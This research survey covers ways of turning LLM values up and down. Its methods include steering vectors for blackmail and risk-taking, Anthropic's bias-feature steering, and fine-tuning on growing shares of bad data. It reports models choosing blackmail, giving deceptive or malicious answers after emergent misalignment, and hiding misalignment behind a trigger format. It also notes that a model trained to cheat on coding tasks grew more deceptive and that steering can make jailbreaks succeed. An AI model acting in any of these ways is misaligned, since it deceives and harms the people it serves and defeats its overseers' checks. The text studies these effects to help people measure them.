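The blackmail column shows a sharp reversal at the last setting, but the coherence column shows that nearly all of the model's answers there were nonsense. At the calm end, most answers still made sense, so the zero blackmail rate there reflects a real change in behavior. Four random vectors of the same length left no coherent answers, so the calm setting is unlikely to have worked by general disruption.

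With only 15 to 20 runs per setting, the fall in blackmail from 67 to 13 percent is too large to plausibly be noise, but the rise from 67 to 80 percent could be, since it amounts to a difference of two or three runs. The evidence that this dial reduces blackmail is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it increases it.

The same experiment tested a vector for the decision itself, made by comparing runs that ended in blackmail with runs that did not. Activations along this vector predicted fairly well whether Gemma was about to choose blackmail, but steering against it lowered the blackmail rate only from 67 percent to between 53 and 60 percent, which was within the noise. Steering had little effect even though the vector pointed largely the same way as the one for desperation. This differs from the result for Sonnet 4.5's preferences, where the vectors that best predicted a choice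 were also the best at changing it.

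## Risk-taking vectors in questionnaires and in decisions

A steering vector can change how a model describes itself without changing what it chooses. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested this by applying the same vector at the same strength while a model answered questionnaires and while it played gambling games. Risk-taking is a disposition, not strictly a value, but it matters in an assistant that gives financial advice.

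Earlier experiments with prompts found a mismatch between models' questionnaire answers and their behavior. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) told models to be agreeable, which raised their self-rated agreeableness but barely changed how often they gave in to a user's opinion. However, a questionnaire and a task are different prompts and may put a model in different internal states, while steering adds the same vector to the model's activations in both.

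### Scoring the games and the questionnaires

In the Columbia Card Task, 32 cards lie face down. Each gain card adds points, while a loss card carries a large penalty and ends the round. The model is told how many loss cards there are and what each kind of card is worth, then states how many cards it would turn over. In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, each pump of a balloon adds money, but the balloon bursts at an unknown point and the money is lost. The model states in advance how many pumps it would make.

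Both games use the same score, the log-odds that the model chooses more than half of the maximum. The experimenters compute it from the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, without sampling. If the model gives a 20 percent probability to turning over 17 or more cards, the score is ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39.

In one questionnaire, the DOSPERT, respondents rate from 1 to 7 how likely they are to do each of 30 risky things, such as "Betting a day's income at the horse races". Its score is the log-odds of answering 5 to 7 rather than 1 to 3. The other, the BFI-44, is a Big Five personality questionnaire that has no questions about risk. Its risk score adds extraversion and openness and subtracts conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism, because people who take more risks tend to score higher on the first two traits and lower on the other three.

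### Nine ways to make a risk vector

The experimenters made vectors in nine ways, which fall into four families.

| Family | What each vector contrasts | Median effect on games | Median effect on questionnaires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task instructions (2 methods) | Orders or intentions to take or avoid risk in the game | 6.2 | 6.9 (BFI-44), 33.4 (DOSPERT) |
| Own choices (2) | Rounds in which the model itself would go far or stop early | 42.1 | 1.8 |
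| Risk descriptions (3) | Risk-seeking and cautious people | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Big Five profiles (2) | Personalities typical of risk-takers and of cautious people | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Each effect is the difference in score between steering up and steering down by the same amount. Suppose steering down gives a 20 percent chance of turning over more than half the cards and steering up gives 40 percent. The log-odds scores are −1.39 and −0.41, a difference of 0.98. The experimenters divided such differences by the standard deviation of the effects of eight random vectors in the same model. If that standard deviation is 0.1, the effect is 9.8 control units. They counted an effect only if it was more than 3.5 units from the average effect of the random vectors, in the intended direction.

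The models were Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Ministral 3 8B. Each case is one method in one model on one measure. Vectors from risk descriptions and Big Five profiles passed this test in 31 of 40 questionnaire cases but in none of the 40 game cases. Vectors from the model's own choices passed in all 16 game cases but had little effect on questionnaires. Only task instructions usually changed both questionnaire answers and behavior in games, passing in 24 of 32 questionnaire cases and 11 of 16 game cases.

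The own-choice vectors also transferred poorly between games, with a vector made from one keeping only 7 percent of its effect on the other. They may not represent a taste for risk, since a model probably turns over more cards when the odds are better. Steering could then make every round look favorable to the model, which would explain why the effect didn't carry over to the balloon game or the questionnaires.

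Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, got a partly different result with Gemma 2 9B. A vector made from words such as "danger" and "safety" barely changed the model's choices between gambles, but vectors based on the model's own choices changed both those choices and its ratings of how risky activities are. However, the two effects came from separate interventions, because they steered at the layer that worked best for each measure (with their main method, layer 39 for gambles and layer 8 for ratings). Rating an activity as dangerous also differs from reporting a willingness to do it.

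### How the effects grow with strength

Kocielnik and colleagues then varied the steering strength from 0.5 to 8. The table shows the effect of steering relative to that of a prompt containing the same text, measured in log-odds, where 1 means the effects are equal. If the response were proportionate, each number would be double the one before.

| Vector and measure | Strength 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
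| Intention to seek gains, questionnaires | 0.81 | 1.63 | 3.40 | 5.94 |
| Intention to seek gains, card game | 0.28 | 0.60 | 1.32 | 3.32 |
| Thrill-seeking description, questionnaires | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Thrill-seeking description, games | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.07 |

The intention vector's effect on questionnaires nearly doubles at each step up to strength 4, and its effect on the card game grows slightly faster. The thrill-seeking vector's effect on questionnaires levels off. Its effect on the games rises at every step, but random vectors also disturb the games more at higher strengths. Relative to random vectors, the trait vectors' average effect on the games stays between 0 and 1.3 control units at every strength. A monotone curve is therefore not enough to show that a trait vector has more effect than a random one.

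In the games, the effect of the own-choice vectors leveled off. Doubling their strength from 2 to 4 multiplied the effect by about 1.5, but doubling it again to 8 multiplied the effect by only 1.03. By then, half of the answers were within two cards or pumps of the minimum or maximum, so the effect had little room to grow.

Averages again hide reversals in individual models. At higher strengths, three of the trait vectors made Qwen more cautious in the card game, even though they pointed toward risk-taking. Each effect is the difference between steering up and steering down, so these curves cannot show whether both directions worked equally well.

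Weak steering doesn't fully explain the gap between questionnaires and games. Used as prompts, the same texts had a median effect 11 times as large as steering at strength 1, but descriptions of traits still moved questionnaire answers roughly six times as far as choices in the games. Task instructions moved both about equally.

### Why the two measures separate

Vectors built from task instructions may work through the instructions' wording. The order to take risks includes "Flip as many cards as possible", so its vector could just push the model toward large numbers. Kocielnik and colleagues built twelve shortcut vectors from contrasts that never mention risk, such as "Always turn over many cards" versus "Always turn over few cards". The vector from that pair shifted the model's play in the card game about one and a half times as far as the vector from the order to take risks.

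They then removed the shortcuts from each steering vector. Removing a shortcut direction q of length 1 from a vector v gives v − (v · q)q, so removing q = (0, 1) from v = (3, 4) leaves (3, 0). The task-instruction vectors kept only 32 percent of their effect on the games and no longer passed the test at any strength, though they kept about 65 percent of their effect on the questionnaires. The own-choice vectors kept 74 percent of their effect on the games.

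This is good evidence that the task instructions had not elicited a general preference for risk. But taking risks in this game means turning over more cards, so the removal may also have eliminated part of the behavior the experimenters wanted to measure.

Vectors that moved the same measure tended to point in more similar directions than vectors that moved different measures. The experimenters also removed from the steering vectors any component along the vectors that moved the other measure, and the steering vectors kept 92 to 102 percent of their effect. This second result is more informative, because nearly any two directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are close to perpendicular.

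The two families of vectors that changed choices in the games were nearly as separate from each other, and kept 92 percent of their effect when the experimenters removed their overlap. So several narrow directions can move each measure, and the models don't seem to have just one direction for reported risk-taking and another for actual risk-taking.

Separate vectors may still depend on the same later steps in the model. To test this, Kocielnik and colleagues removed directions from the model's activations at every layer, which also removes any trace of them that forms after the vector is added. Removing the other families' directions cut the own-choice vectors' effect on the games to 40 percent, and the trait vectors' effect on questionnaires to between 32 and 38 percent.

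Removing the twelve shortcut directions stopped steering from changing the questionnaire answers, while removing twelve random directions made almost no difference. But removing the shortcut directions also shifted the unsteered models' answers. It may have damaged the models' ability to turn any internal change into a numerical rating, in which case the loss of steering would be weak evidence about risk.

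### Combining vectors to restore agreement

If one vector moves decisions and another moves self-description, adding them should move both. Kocielnik and colleagues blended an own-choice vector B with a trait vector S, both of length 1:

v = (1 − β)B + βS

They rescaled the blend to length 1 before steering. The weight β ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. When B and S are at right angles and weighted equally, the rescaled blend has a component of 0.71 along each.

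The two measures moved in the same direction in 91 percent of cases. With the sign of S reversed, they moved in opposite directions in 77 percent of cases (69 to 89 percent, depending on the model). A model can therefore report more caution while taking more risk, and this was about as easy to produce as the opposite combination. These rates exclude cases in which S alone did not shift the questionnaire answers as intended. Including them lowers the 77 percent to 70.5 percent.

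Agreement here means only that both scores moved in the same direction, not by similar amounts. With S reversed, raising the weight β from 0.3 to 0.7 increased the share of opposite movements from 66 to 87 percent, but reduced the effect on the card game from 42.4 control units to 8.8.

The blend adjusts two separate vectors with one setting. It doesn't link self-description to decisions inside the model, so another influence could still change the decisions without changing the self-description. A developer would probably also need a new B for each kind of decision, because own-choice vectors hardly transfer between games.

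### Are the games too narrow and the models too small?

The most serious objection is that these games are a poor measure of risk-taking. The model gives one number without turning over a card or seeing a balloon burst, so its "behavior" looks rather like another questionnaire answer. In the balloon task, the valid answers had only about 4 percent of the probability, because the models rarely replied with a bare number. Kocielnik and colleagues also note that people's scores on such games correlate only weakly with each other and with questionnaires. A trait vector that doesn't change a model's choices in the card game might still change its investment advice.

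This objection limits what we can conclude from the study about risk-taking in general, but it doesn't make the questionnaire a valid test of conduct. If a questionnaire can't predict how many cards a model will turn over, a developer needs separate evidence that it predicts which shares the model will buy.

Changing the questionnaire may not make self-reports match behavior. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) replaced human personality traits with traits derived from how language models behave, and the two matched only for verbosity.

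Large size alone does not make a model's behavior consistent with its stated intentions. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) prompted 11 mostly larger models and compared their stated intentions with their behavior on four tasks. When the two came from separate conversations, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation, of about 0.65. For the much larger Qwen 235B, the correlation fell from 0.72 within one conversation to −0.14 across two. In the card game, the average correlation was only 0.22 within a conversation and 0.12 across two.

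Steering a larger model has produced some agreement between questionnaire and scenario scores. In *Exploitation Without Deception*, Berg and Lulla (2026) steered Llama 3.3 70B toward manipulative, narcissistic and callous traits using features (interpretable components of the model's activations). At strengths of 0, 0.2 and 0.4, its questionnaire score rose from 2.56 to 2.72 to 3.31 out of 5, and its score on workplace and social scenarios rose from 1.38 to 1.60 to 2.15. Both scores increased monotonically, but they rose much more between 0.2 and 0.4 than between 0 and 0.2.

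Berg and Lulla found those features by comparing the model's answers in a dark persona with its answers in a kind one. When they instead chose features by searching the labels for words such as "narcissistic", the questionnaire score rose to 2.96 but the scenario score didn't rise. The scenarios also used ratings on a five-point scale, with only five trials per setting, so this is weaker evidence about conduct than the name "behavioral" suggests.

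Trait vectors can change a model's decisions in games with money, but sometimes in the direction opposite to the trait. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, an altruism vector raised Qwen2.5 7B's average gift to another player from $15 to $55 out of $100. As the strength of a forgiveness vector rose, a judge model rated the answers as more forgiving, but the choices in several games became less forgiving. At high strengths, the model wrote about carefully rebuilding trust but sent the other player only about $30.

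Steering can also change a different behavior from the intended one. Yap's vector for how an agent handles risk changed how often the agent consulted the user about three times as much as it changed the agent's handling of risk. A smooth curve on a risk questionnaire would reveal neither problem. To set an agent's appetite for risk, a developer has to measure the decisions the agent will actually make at each steering strength, and check its other actions too.

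## Turning social-bias features up and down

Making a risk vector requires choosing what to contrast, but using a sparse autoencoder does not. This network learns, without labels, to split a model's activations into a very large number of directions called features, each of which can serve as a dial. In October 2024, Anthropic turned 29 of these dials on Claude 3 Sonnet and measured 11 kinds of social and political bias.

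### From a feature to a dial

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained sparse autoencoders on activations from halfway through Sonnet's layers. The largest had about 34 million features. For each token, the autoencoder turns the activation x into one number per feature, fᵢ(x), which is never negative. It then rebuilds the activation by adding up the features' directions dᵢ in those amounts:

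x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

where b is a constant. Training penalizes both errors in the rebuilt activation and large values of f, so nearly all the numbers end up at zero. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. Nobody decides in advance what a feature stands for. Researchers label it afterward, from the texts in which it is most active.

To steer, Templeton and colleagues clamp a feature, which means fixing its number at a chosen multiple c of its highest value m in the training data. They leave the other features alone, along with whatever part of the activation the autoencoder failed to rebuild. The activation becomes

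x′ = x + (cm − f(x))d

If the feature's maximum is 4 and its value on the current token is 1, a setting of 5 adds 19d to raise that value to 20. On a token where the feature is inactive, the same setting adds 20d.

With the Golden Gate Bridge feature set to ten times its maximum, Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. Templeton and colleagues typically tried settings from −10 to 10 times the maximum, and found that at around ±100 the model produced nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly. To change the model's behavior, they usually had to set a feature beyond the values it reaches on its own, perhaps because related features are normally active at the same time.

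### Twenty-nine features and eleven biases

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes a slightly different dial, which adds a constant amount of the feature's direction, so 0 means no steering. The researchers measured bias with BBQ, a question set covering nine categories, including age, religion and disability, and with multiple-choice questions about abortion and immigration. They measured capability with MMLU and with PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research.

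The experiment used nine settings between −20 and 20. From −5 to 5, none of the 29 features reduced MMLU accuracy much. Outside that range, accuracy fell sharply, in some cases until the model was unusable. The range was mostly the same on PubMedQA. Its limits are approximate because the nine settings were spread so widely.

Durmus and colleagues (2024) give an example of the loss in the appendix to *Evaluating feature steering*. They asked Sonnet to complete the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and" with the "gender bias awareness" feature at different settings. With the feature at 0, Sonnet gave several endings, using both "he" and "she". At 5, it gave one ending, with "she", and briefly explained that nursing has historically been a female field. At 12, it rambled about women in elementary teaching instead of completing the sentence.

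Within the useful range, features changed the biases they were named for and other biases as well. The table gives changes between −5 and 5, apparently in percentage points.

| Feature | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Gender bias awareness | Gender bias | +10 |
| Gender bias awareness | Age bias | +13 |
| Pro-life, anti-abortion | Anti-abortion answers | +50 |
| Pro-life, anti-abortion | Anti-immigration answers | +21.6 |
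| Immigrants taking jobs | Anti-immigration answers | +3.9 |
| Left-wing politics | Anti-abortion answers | −47 |
| Left-wing politics | Anti-immigration answers | −25 |
| Political neutrality | Anti-abortion answers | +18 |

The pro-life feature changed immigration answers over five times as much as the immigration feature did. This may be partly because labels describe the texts that activate a feature, and a text about immigrants taking jobs may argue for or against the idea. For the same reason, turning up "awareness" of gender bias could make answers more biased. The neutrality result makes some sense, since anti-abortion answers rose from 32 to 50 percent, which is an even split.

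Two features, for neutrality and for multiple perspectives, tended to lower all nine BBQ bias scores. Raising the multiple-perspectives feature from 0 to 5 cut age bias by 17 percent and disability bias by 7 percent. The neutrality feature also slightly lowered Sonnet's accuracy on BBQ. It may have made the model answer "can't be determined" more often, which avoids stereotypes but is wrong when the text gives the answer.

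These figures mostly compare the two ends of the range, so they can't show whether behavior changed evenly in between. Anthropic sampled only ten answers per question, and the curves fluctuated most around 0, where a small reversal would be hardest to tell from noise.

### The same questions with prompts

For comparison, Durmus and colleagues also used the prompt as a dial in the appendix. They told Sonnet to hold one of five positions on abortion, then asked it about both topics.

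| Position in the prompt | Anti-abortion answers | Anti-immigration answers |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly for abortion rights | 13.1% | 40.9% |
| Generally for abortion rights | 12.8% | 16.3% |
| Mixed feelings | 46.5% | 34.2% |
| Generally against abortion | 83.0% | 51.5% |
| Strongly against abortion | 68.1% | 48.5% |

The effect reverses at the top of the dial, where "strongly" produced 15 points fewer anti-abortion answers than "generally". The side effect on immigration isn't monotone either. In three of the four comparisons between "strongly" and "generally", the stronger wording moved answers toward 50 percent, and in the fourth, answers stayed within two points of 50 percent. This would happen if Sonnet sometimes answered at random instead of playing the extreme role, although Durmus and colleagues don't test this. The prompts also differ in more than intensity, since the "generally"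 versions allow exceptions.

So either method can cause side effects across topics, not just feature steering. Sonnet seems to have learned that opinions on abortion and immigration go together.

### Capability lost when steering succeeds

Anthropic used MMLU scores to choose its useful range, so it is unsurprising that the scores held up there. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) instead tested Goodfire's commercial tool Auto Steer at its default strength. Auto Steer turns a request such as "be funny" into settings for several features at once. The researchers tried 14 such requests on Llama models reasoning through 171 MMLU questions, and GPT-4o mini scored the answers for the requested behavior and coherence.

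| Model and method | Behavior (of 5) | Coherence (of 5) | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, no request | 2.78 | 4.6 | 64.1% |
| Prompt | 2.98 | 4.6 | 66.2% |
| Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.2 | 46.3% |
| Both | 3.86 | 2.5 | 52.9% |
| Llama 70B, no request | 3.09 | 4.9 | 85.5% |
| Prompt | 3.11 | 4.9 | 86.9% |
| Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.9 | 73.4% |
| Both | 3.33 | 4.4 | 79.0% |

The loss of accuracy varied a lot between requests. In the 8B model, steering toward "concise" left accuracy at 60.8 percent, while "educational" brought it down to 24.7 percent, about what guessing among four options would give. Some of the loss came from formatting errors rather than lost knowledge, because an answer without the required tag counted as wrong.

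Sprejer and colleagues conclude that prompting gives the best overall balance. That is reasonable advice, but the comparison gives prompting an advantage. On the 70B model, the prompt raised the behavior score by only 0.02 points, so it had little opportunity to reduce accuracy. A fairer test would lower Auto Steer's strength until both methods changed behavior equally, then compare accuracy. Sprejer and colleagues tested one strength and acknowledge that a lower one might do better.

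The behavior scores also clustered at 1 and 5. Most answers showed either none of the requested style or all of it, so an average of 3.34 describes very few of them.

### How narrow the useful range can be

*The Eiffel Tower Llama* provides the missing sweep of steering strengths, though for a topic rather than a value. It steers Llama 3.1 8B with a single Eiffel Tower feature at layer 15, where activations typically have a length of about 15. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 2 for mentioning the tower, following the instruction and reading fluently.

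Nothing happened below a strength of 5. Mentions of the tower rose between 5 and 10, with a threshold around 7 to 9, and then fell as the text degenerated into strings like "E E E E". The best strength was 8.5, a little over half the length of a typical activation. Even at that strength, results varied widely between prompts.

At 8.5, answers to 400 prompts averaged 1.03 for the tower, 1.35 for following instructions and 0.78 for fluency, but their combined score averaged only 0.44. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any is zero and otherwise at least 1. At least 56 percent of the answers must therefore have scored zero on at least one measure. With an ordinary prompt asking the model to mention the tower, the combined score averaged 1.67.

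Steering strengths don't carry over between models. The feature's highest natural value was 4.77, so a strength of 8.5 is about 1.8 times the maximum. Anthropic's setting of 5 would mean a push of 24 here, which is longer than the activation and far into the range where the output is gibberish. Strengths don't carry over between features either. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) found that a feature whose direction has many close neighbors crosses a refusal threshold at a much smaller strength than an isolated one. So even if all 29 of Anthropic's features share a range that is safe for MMLU, as they may, a setting of 3 could cross the threshold for one feature but not another.

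### Three kinds of specificity

MMLU covers only one way for steering to go wrong. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, use the word specificity for changing the target and nothing else, and divide it into three kinds:

- General specificity: the model stays fluent and keeps its unrelated abilities.
- Control specificity: closely related behavior that should stay the same does so.
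- Robustness specificity: that related behavior also survives unusual or hostile inputs.

They steered four models of up to 8 billion parameters to stop refusing harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife. The steered models should still refuse requests that really are harmful. To test hostile inputs, they put jailbreaks, text designed to get around a model's safeguards, in front of the harmful requests. They used difference-of-means vectors and four other methods, none based on sparse autoencoders, so the results apply to features only by analogy.

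The table shows difference-of-means steering on Llama 3.1 8B.

| Check | Unsteered | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests answered | 84% | +8 |
| MMLU accuracy | 55% | −7 |
| Math accuracy | 45% | +5 |
| Safe responses to harmful requests | 97% | −4 |
| Safe responses when a jailbreak precedes them | 55% | −28 |

Only the last row shows a serious problem. Safety under jailbreaks fell by 5 to 30 points in all 20 combinations of model and method, even though Goyal and Daumé had included refusals of harmful requests among the examples the steering was meant to preserve. They suggest that steering a model toward answering harmless requests also pushes it toward answering jailbreaks, because jailbreaks make harmful requests look harmless. The activations jailbreaks produce do lie close to those for harmless requests.

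The same thing happened when they steered models to rely on a supplied document over what they had learned in training. Llama 3.1 8B answered about as accurately as before when it had no document, but its accuracy fell from 46 to 25 percent when it was given an irrelevant one.

Each method ran at one chosen strength, so these results don't show whether the weakness grows gradually or appears at a threshold.

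### Do more tests always find more side effects?

A wider set of tests may reveal no new side effects, even though Anthropic's off-target results, and the jailbreak results even more so, might suggest that it always will. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), steering usually changed accuracy on both MMLU and TriviaQA, another test of factual knowledge, by less than 5 percent, but it made jailbreaks succeed more often. Ten more knowledge tests would probably have missed that increase too, because a test can detect a side effect only if it gives the behavior a chance to occur. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) applies this principle when measuring how each steered behavior affects the others.

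Broad testing also makes the result for each concept less precise. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) applies eleven measures, including MMLU and BBQ, to as many as 500 concepts, with 20 MMLU questions for each. If a model normally gets 60 percent right, the standard error on 20 questions is 11 points, so a ten-point loss from one concept could easily go unnoticed. The average over 500 concepts is far more precise, but a developer who wants to use one feature needs to know that feature's effect.

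Testing many combinations also produces more false alarms. Anthropic's 29 features and 11 biases make 319 combinations, and at the usual 5 percent significance level about 16 of them would look like effects even if steering did nothing. Correcting for this means requiring stronger evidence for each result, so testing more combinations can make a real but modest side effect harder to establish. Duan (2026) had this problem with GPT-2 in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, where a difference in side effects between two groups of features had a p-value of 0.02 and remained significant after a mild correction but not after a strict one.

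A bias test may cover the right subject and still miss the problem. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* compares steering against stereotypes in models before and after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, steering suppressed stereotyped answers, as intended. Afterward, it mainly suppressed unrelated answers, a change that the aggregate scores didn't show. Counting the kinds of answers that replaced the stereotyped ones would have been more useful than adding another bias benchmark.

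The choice of tests therefore matters more than their number, and all of them should run at the same dial setting. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) requires control, preserved ability and robustness at one fixed setting, so a developer can't report the target effect at high strength and the side effects at low strength.

### Which controls are needed

As in the risk-taking experiments, random directions help show whether an effect comes from a vector's meaning or just from disturbing the model. Real vectors usually produce the target behavior far more often than random directions do. In *Genesis Steering* (2026), a random direction produced it 1 percent of the time at a strength where real vectors produced it 87 to 98 percent of the time.

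The comparison is much closer for side effects. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) measures how much steering shifts a model's next-token probabilities.

| Strength | Real vector | Matched random direction |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.019 | 0.011 |
| 20 | 0.076 | 0.041 |
| 40 | 0.303 | 0.181 |

The random push causes more than half as much change as the real one at every strength, so not all of the change can be attributed to the vector's meaning. Each doubling of the real vector's strength quadruples the shift, which matches the quadratic growth that theory predicts for small pushes.

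Anthropic did not report a control that steered the model in a random direction, so the 13-point rise in age bias is hard to interpret. The political results are more convincing because the pro-life feature raised both anti-abortion and anti-immigration answers, while the left-wing feature lowered both. A general disruption of the model would be unlikely to produce that pattern.

Random directions are an incomplete control because a model may respond less to an arbitrary direction than to one it normally uses. Unrelated features are a better control. Anthropic's 29 features included one for Asian food, which should not affect opinions on abortion. Duan compared features with similar overall effects on the output, using new text. In Llama 3.1 8B, features that Duan had predicted would steer cleanly disturbed about a quarter fewer other features, per unit of effect, than those predicted to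 be messy. The two groups' overall effects were almost identical, at 12.82 and 12.85, so weaker influence on the model does not explain the difference.

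## Fine-tuning on a growing share of slanted or flawed examples

A developer can also shift a model's values by changing the examples it learns from. The dial is then the share of those examples that are slanted or wrong.

Most experiments with this dial concern emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 by training GPT-4o to write insecure code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI later trained GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance. They then asked it for ways to make money quickly, and its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. These experiments concern values in the strict sense, such as honesty and not harming people.

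### Thresholds for health advice and code

Wang and colleagues tested how much bad data the effect requires by training GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples, varying the share that were flawed. One series mixed secure and insecure code, and the other mixed correct and subtly incorrect health advice. A grader model then judged the fine-tuned models' answers to 44 questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. An answer counted as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

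Mild misalignment appeared when 25 percent of the health advice was wrong. With code, it took 75 percent.

Two features of the experiment may exaggerate this gap. Ten of the 44 questions are about health, so the test is closer to the health examples than to the code. Code also produced less misalignment than advice even when every example was bad. If the code curve is a lower version of the health curve, its rise would become visible at a higher share of bad examples, even if both curves began to rise at the same point.

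### A feature that rises before the behavior

Wang and colleagues also used a sparse autoencoder to look for changes inside the model. They found a feature they call "toxic persona", which is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Steering toward it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering away from it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

In both domains, this feature became substantially more active when only 5 percent of the examples were bad and the misalignment score was still zero. The model can therefore change internally below the threshold at which its measured behavior changes. As with steering, bad answers may also become more common but stay too rare to show up in the test.

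The feature gives an early warning, but it doesn't show when the behavior will follow. It rose at 5 percent bad data in both domains, although visible misalignment took three times as much bad data in one as in the other. It also rose in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks. That model scored zero on the misalignment test but became more deceptive in other ways.

Researchers disagree about whether such personas explain the effect. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models, and steering with a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62 percent. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the effect is fundamentally different from a change of persona. They measured how far each test question lay from the training data in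 the original model's activations. Questions closer to the training data drew more evil answers, with an average Spearman's correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness. If they are right, the share of flawed examples at which misalignment appears should depend on the test questions.

### Why ordinary questions can miss the change

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) give an example of this dependence. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat, with the share of insecure code ranging from 0 to 100 percent. They then asked each model eight general questions, both plainly and with a system prompt telling it to write its answer as a Python string.

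| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o, plain | GPT-4o, Python format | GPT-4.1, plain | GPT-4.1, Python format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

Raising the share of insecure training examples to as much as 90 percent had almost no effect on the models' answers to the plain questions. When the questions used the Python format, the same models gave misaligned answers even when only 5 percent of the training examples were insecure. The Python format resembles the insecure examples and the plain questions resemble the helpful chat, so the models seem to have learned to behave differently in the two settings.

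With the Python format, the average rate rose at every step but not in proportion to the share. It was 22.3 percent at a share of 20 percent. If GPT-4o's rate starts near zero, a proportionate increase would have brought it to 100 percent at a share of 90 percent, but it rose by less than three points between those two shares.

The average also hides reversals. When the experimenters offered GPT-4o one wish, its misalignment peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code and then fell. They trained six models instead of three at the 20, 50 and 90 percent shares, and the confidence intervals at the peak and the trough didn't overlap, so noise is an unlikely explanation. On some other questions, misalignment appeared abruptly once the share passed a threshold.

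### Medical errors at shares from 1 to 50 percent

Lower shares matter more in practice, because a developer is more likely to overlook a few bad examples than thousands. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, added bad medical advice to a standard set of instructions and answers. Their percentages are relative to the number of clean examples, so 50 percent means one bad example for every two clean ones. The table shows how often the model's reasoning was honest but its final answer was deceptive.

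| Bad examples | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25.7% | 18.9% |
| 2% | not given | 22.8% |
| 5% | 21.1% | 25.0% |
| 10% | 26.0% | 26.1% |
| 20% | 23.5% | 26.3% |
| 30% | 30.6% | not given |
| 50% | 26.7% | not given |

Hu and colleagues conclude that Llama needs about 30 percent bad data to become clearly more deceptive, while Qwen needs only 2 percent. The evidence for Llama's threshold is weak. Judging from the reported rates, each score is based on about 180 test scenarios, which gives it a margin of error of roughly six points, and Llama's deception rate fell again at 50 percent bad data. Qwen's rate rose at every step, with most of the increase between 0 and 5 percent bad data, but each step is also small enough to be noise.

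An effect appeared at lower shares of bad data on MASK, which tests whether models lie under pressure. With 1 percent bad data, Qwen's honesty score was 25 percent lower than the original model's, and Llama's was 8 percent lower. Both models' scores for knowledge, math and coding stayed roughly level as the share of bad data rose, so ordinary capability tests would not have revealed the problem.

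Larger models also reacted to very small shares. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a report from Shanghai AI Lab, tested four models with 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent bad medical data. At 1 percent, dishonesty on MASK was already about 30 points higher than in the original model for Qwen3-235B and 24 points higher for Seed-OSS-36B. Higher shares added only modest increases, so the effect is monotone but comes mostly in the first step. Some of that first jump could come from fine-tuning in general, because the baseline is the original model, not one fine-tuned only on clean data.

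Slanted feedback had a more gradual effect. Hu and colleagues simulated therapy chats in which some users had unhealthy or unethical aims, then trained Llama 3.1 8B on the conversations that users rated highest. With 0, 10, 20, 50 and 100 percent such users, the model's deception rate was 27.9, 30.5, 28.8, 33.5 and 36.5 percent. The dip at 20 percent is small enough to be noise. A second training method, which also used the lowest-rated conversations as examples to avoid, gave a flatter curve that ended at 32.2 percent.

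The share of bad data is only a rough measure of the dose. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) found that some bad examples contribute more to misalignment than others, and that the most influential ones differ between model families and sizes. Two training sets that are each 10 percent bad can therefore have different effects. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that two models with the same misalignment rate may also misbehave in different ways.

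### When more of the unusual data has less effect

Adding clean data can even strengthen a trait. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained small models to name birds. The training answers used obsolete 19th-century names when the request came from "Michael" and names still in use today when it came from "James" or "Alice". Some models then adopted a broad 19th-century persona on unrelated questions, but mainly when the prompt included the name Michael.

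With 5,000 training examples, this persona was most common at intermediate shares of old names. It appeared in at most 4.9 percent of answers when the names were all old or all current. In a similar experiment, 58.7 percent of answers were in German when examples from the German-speaking source made up 30 percent of the data, but none were when those examples were absent or made up all of the data.

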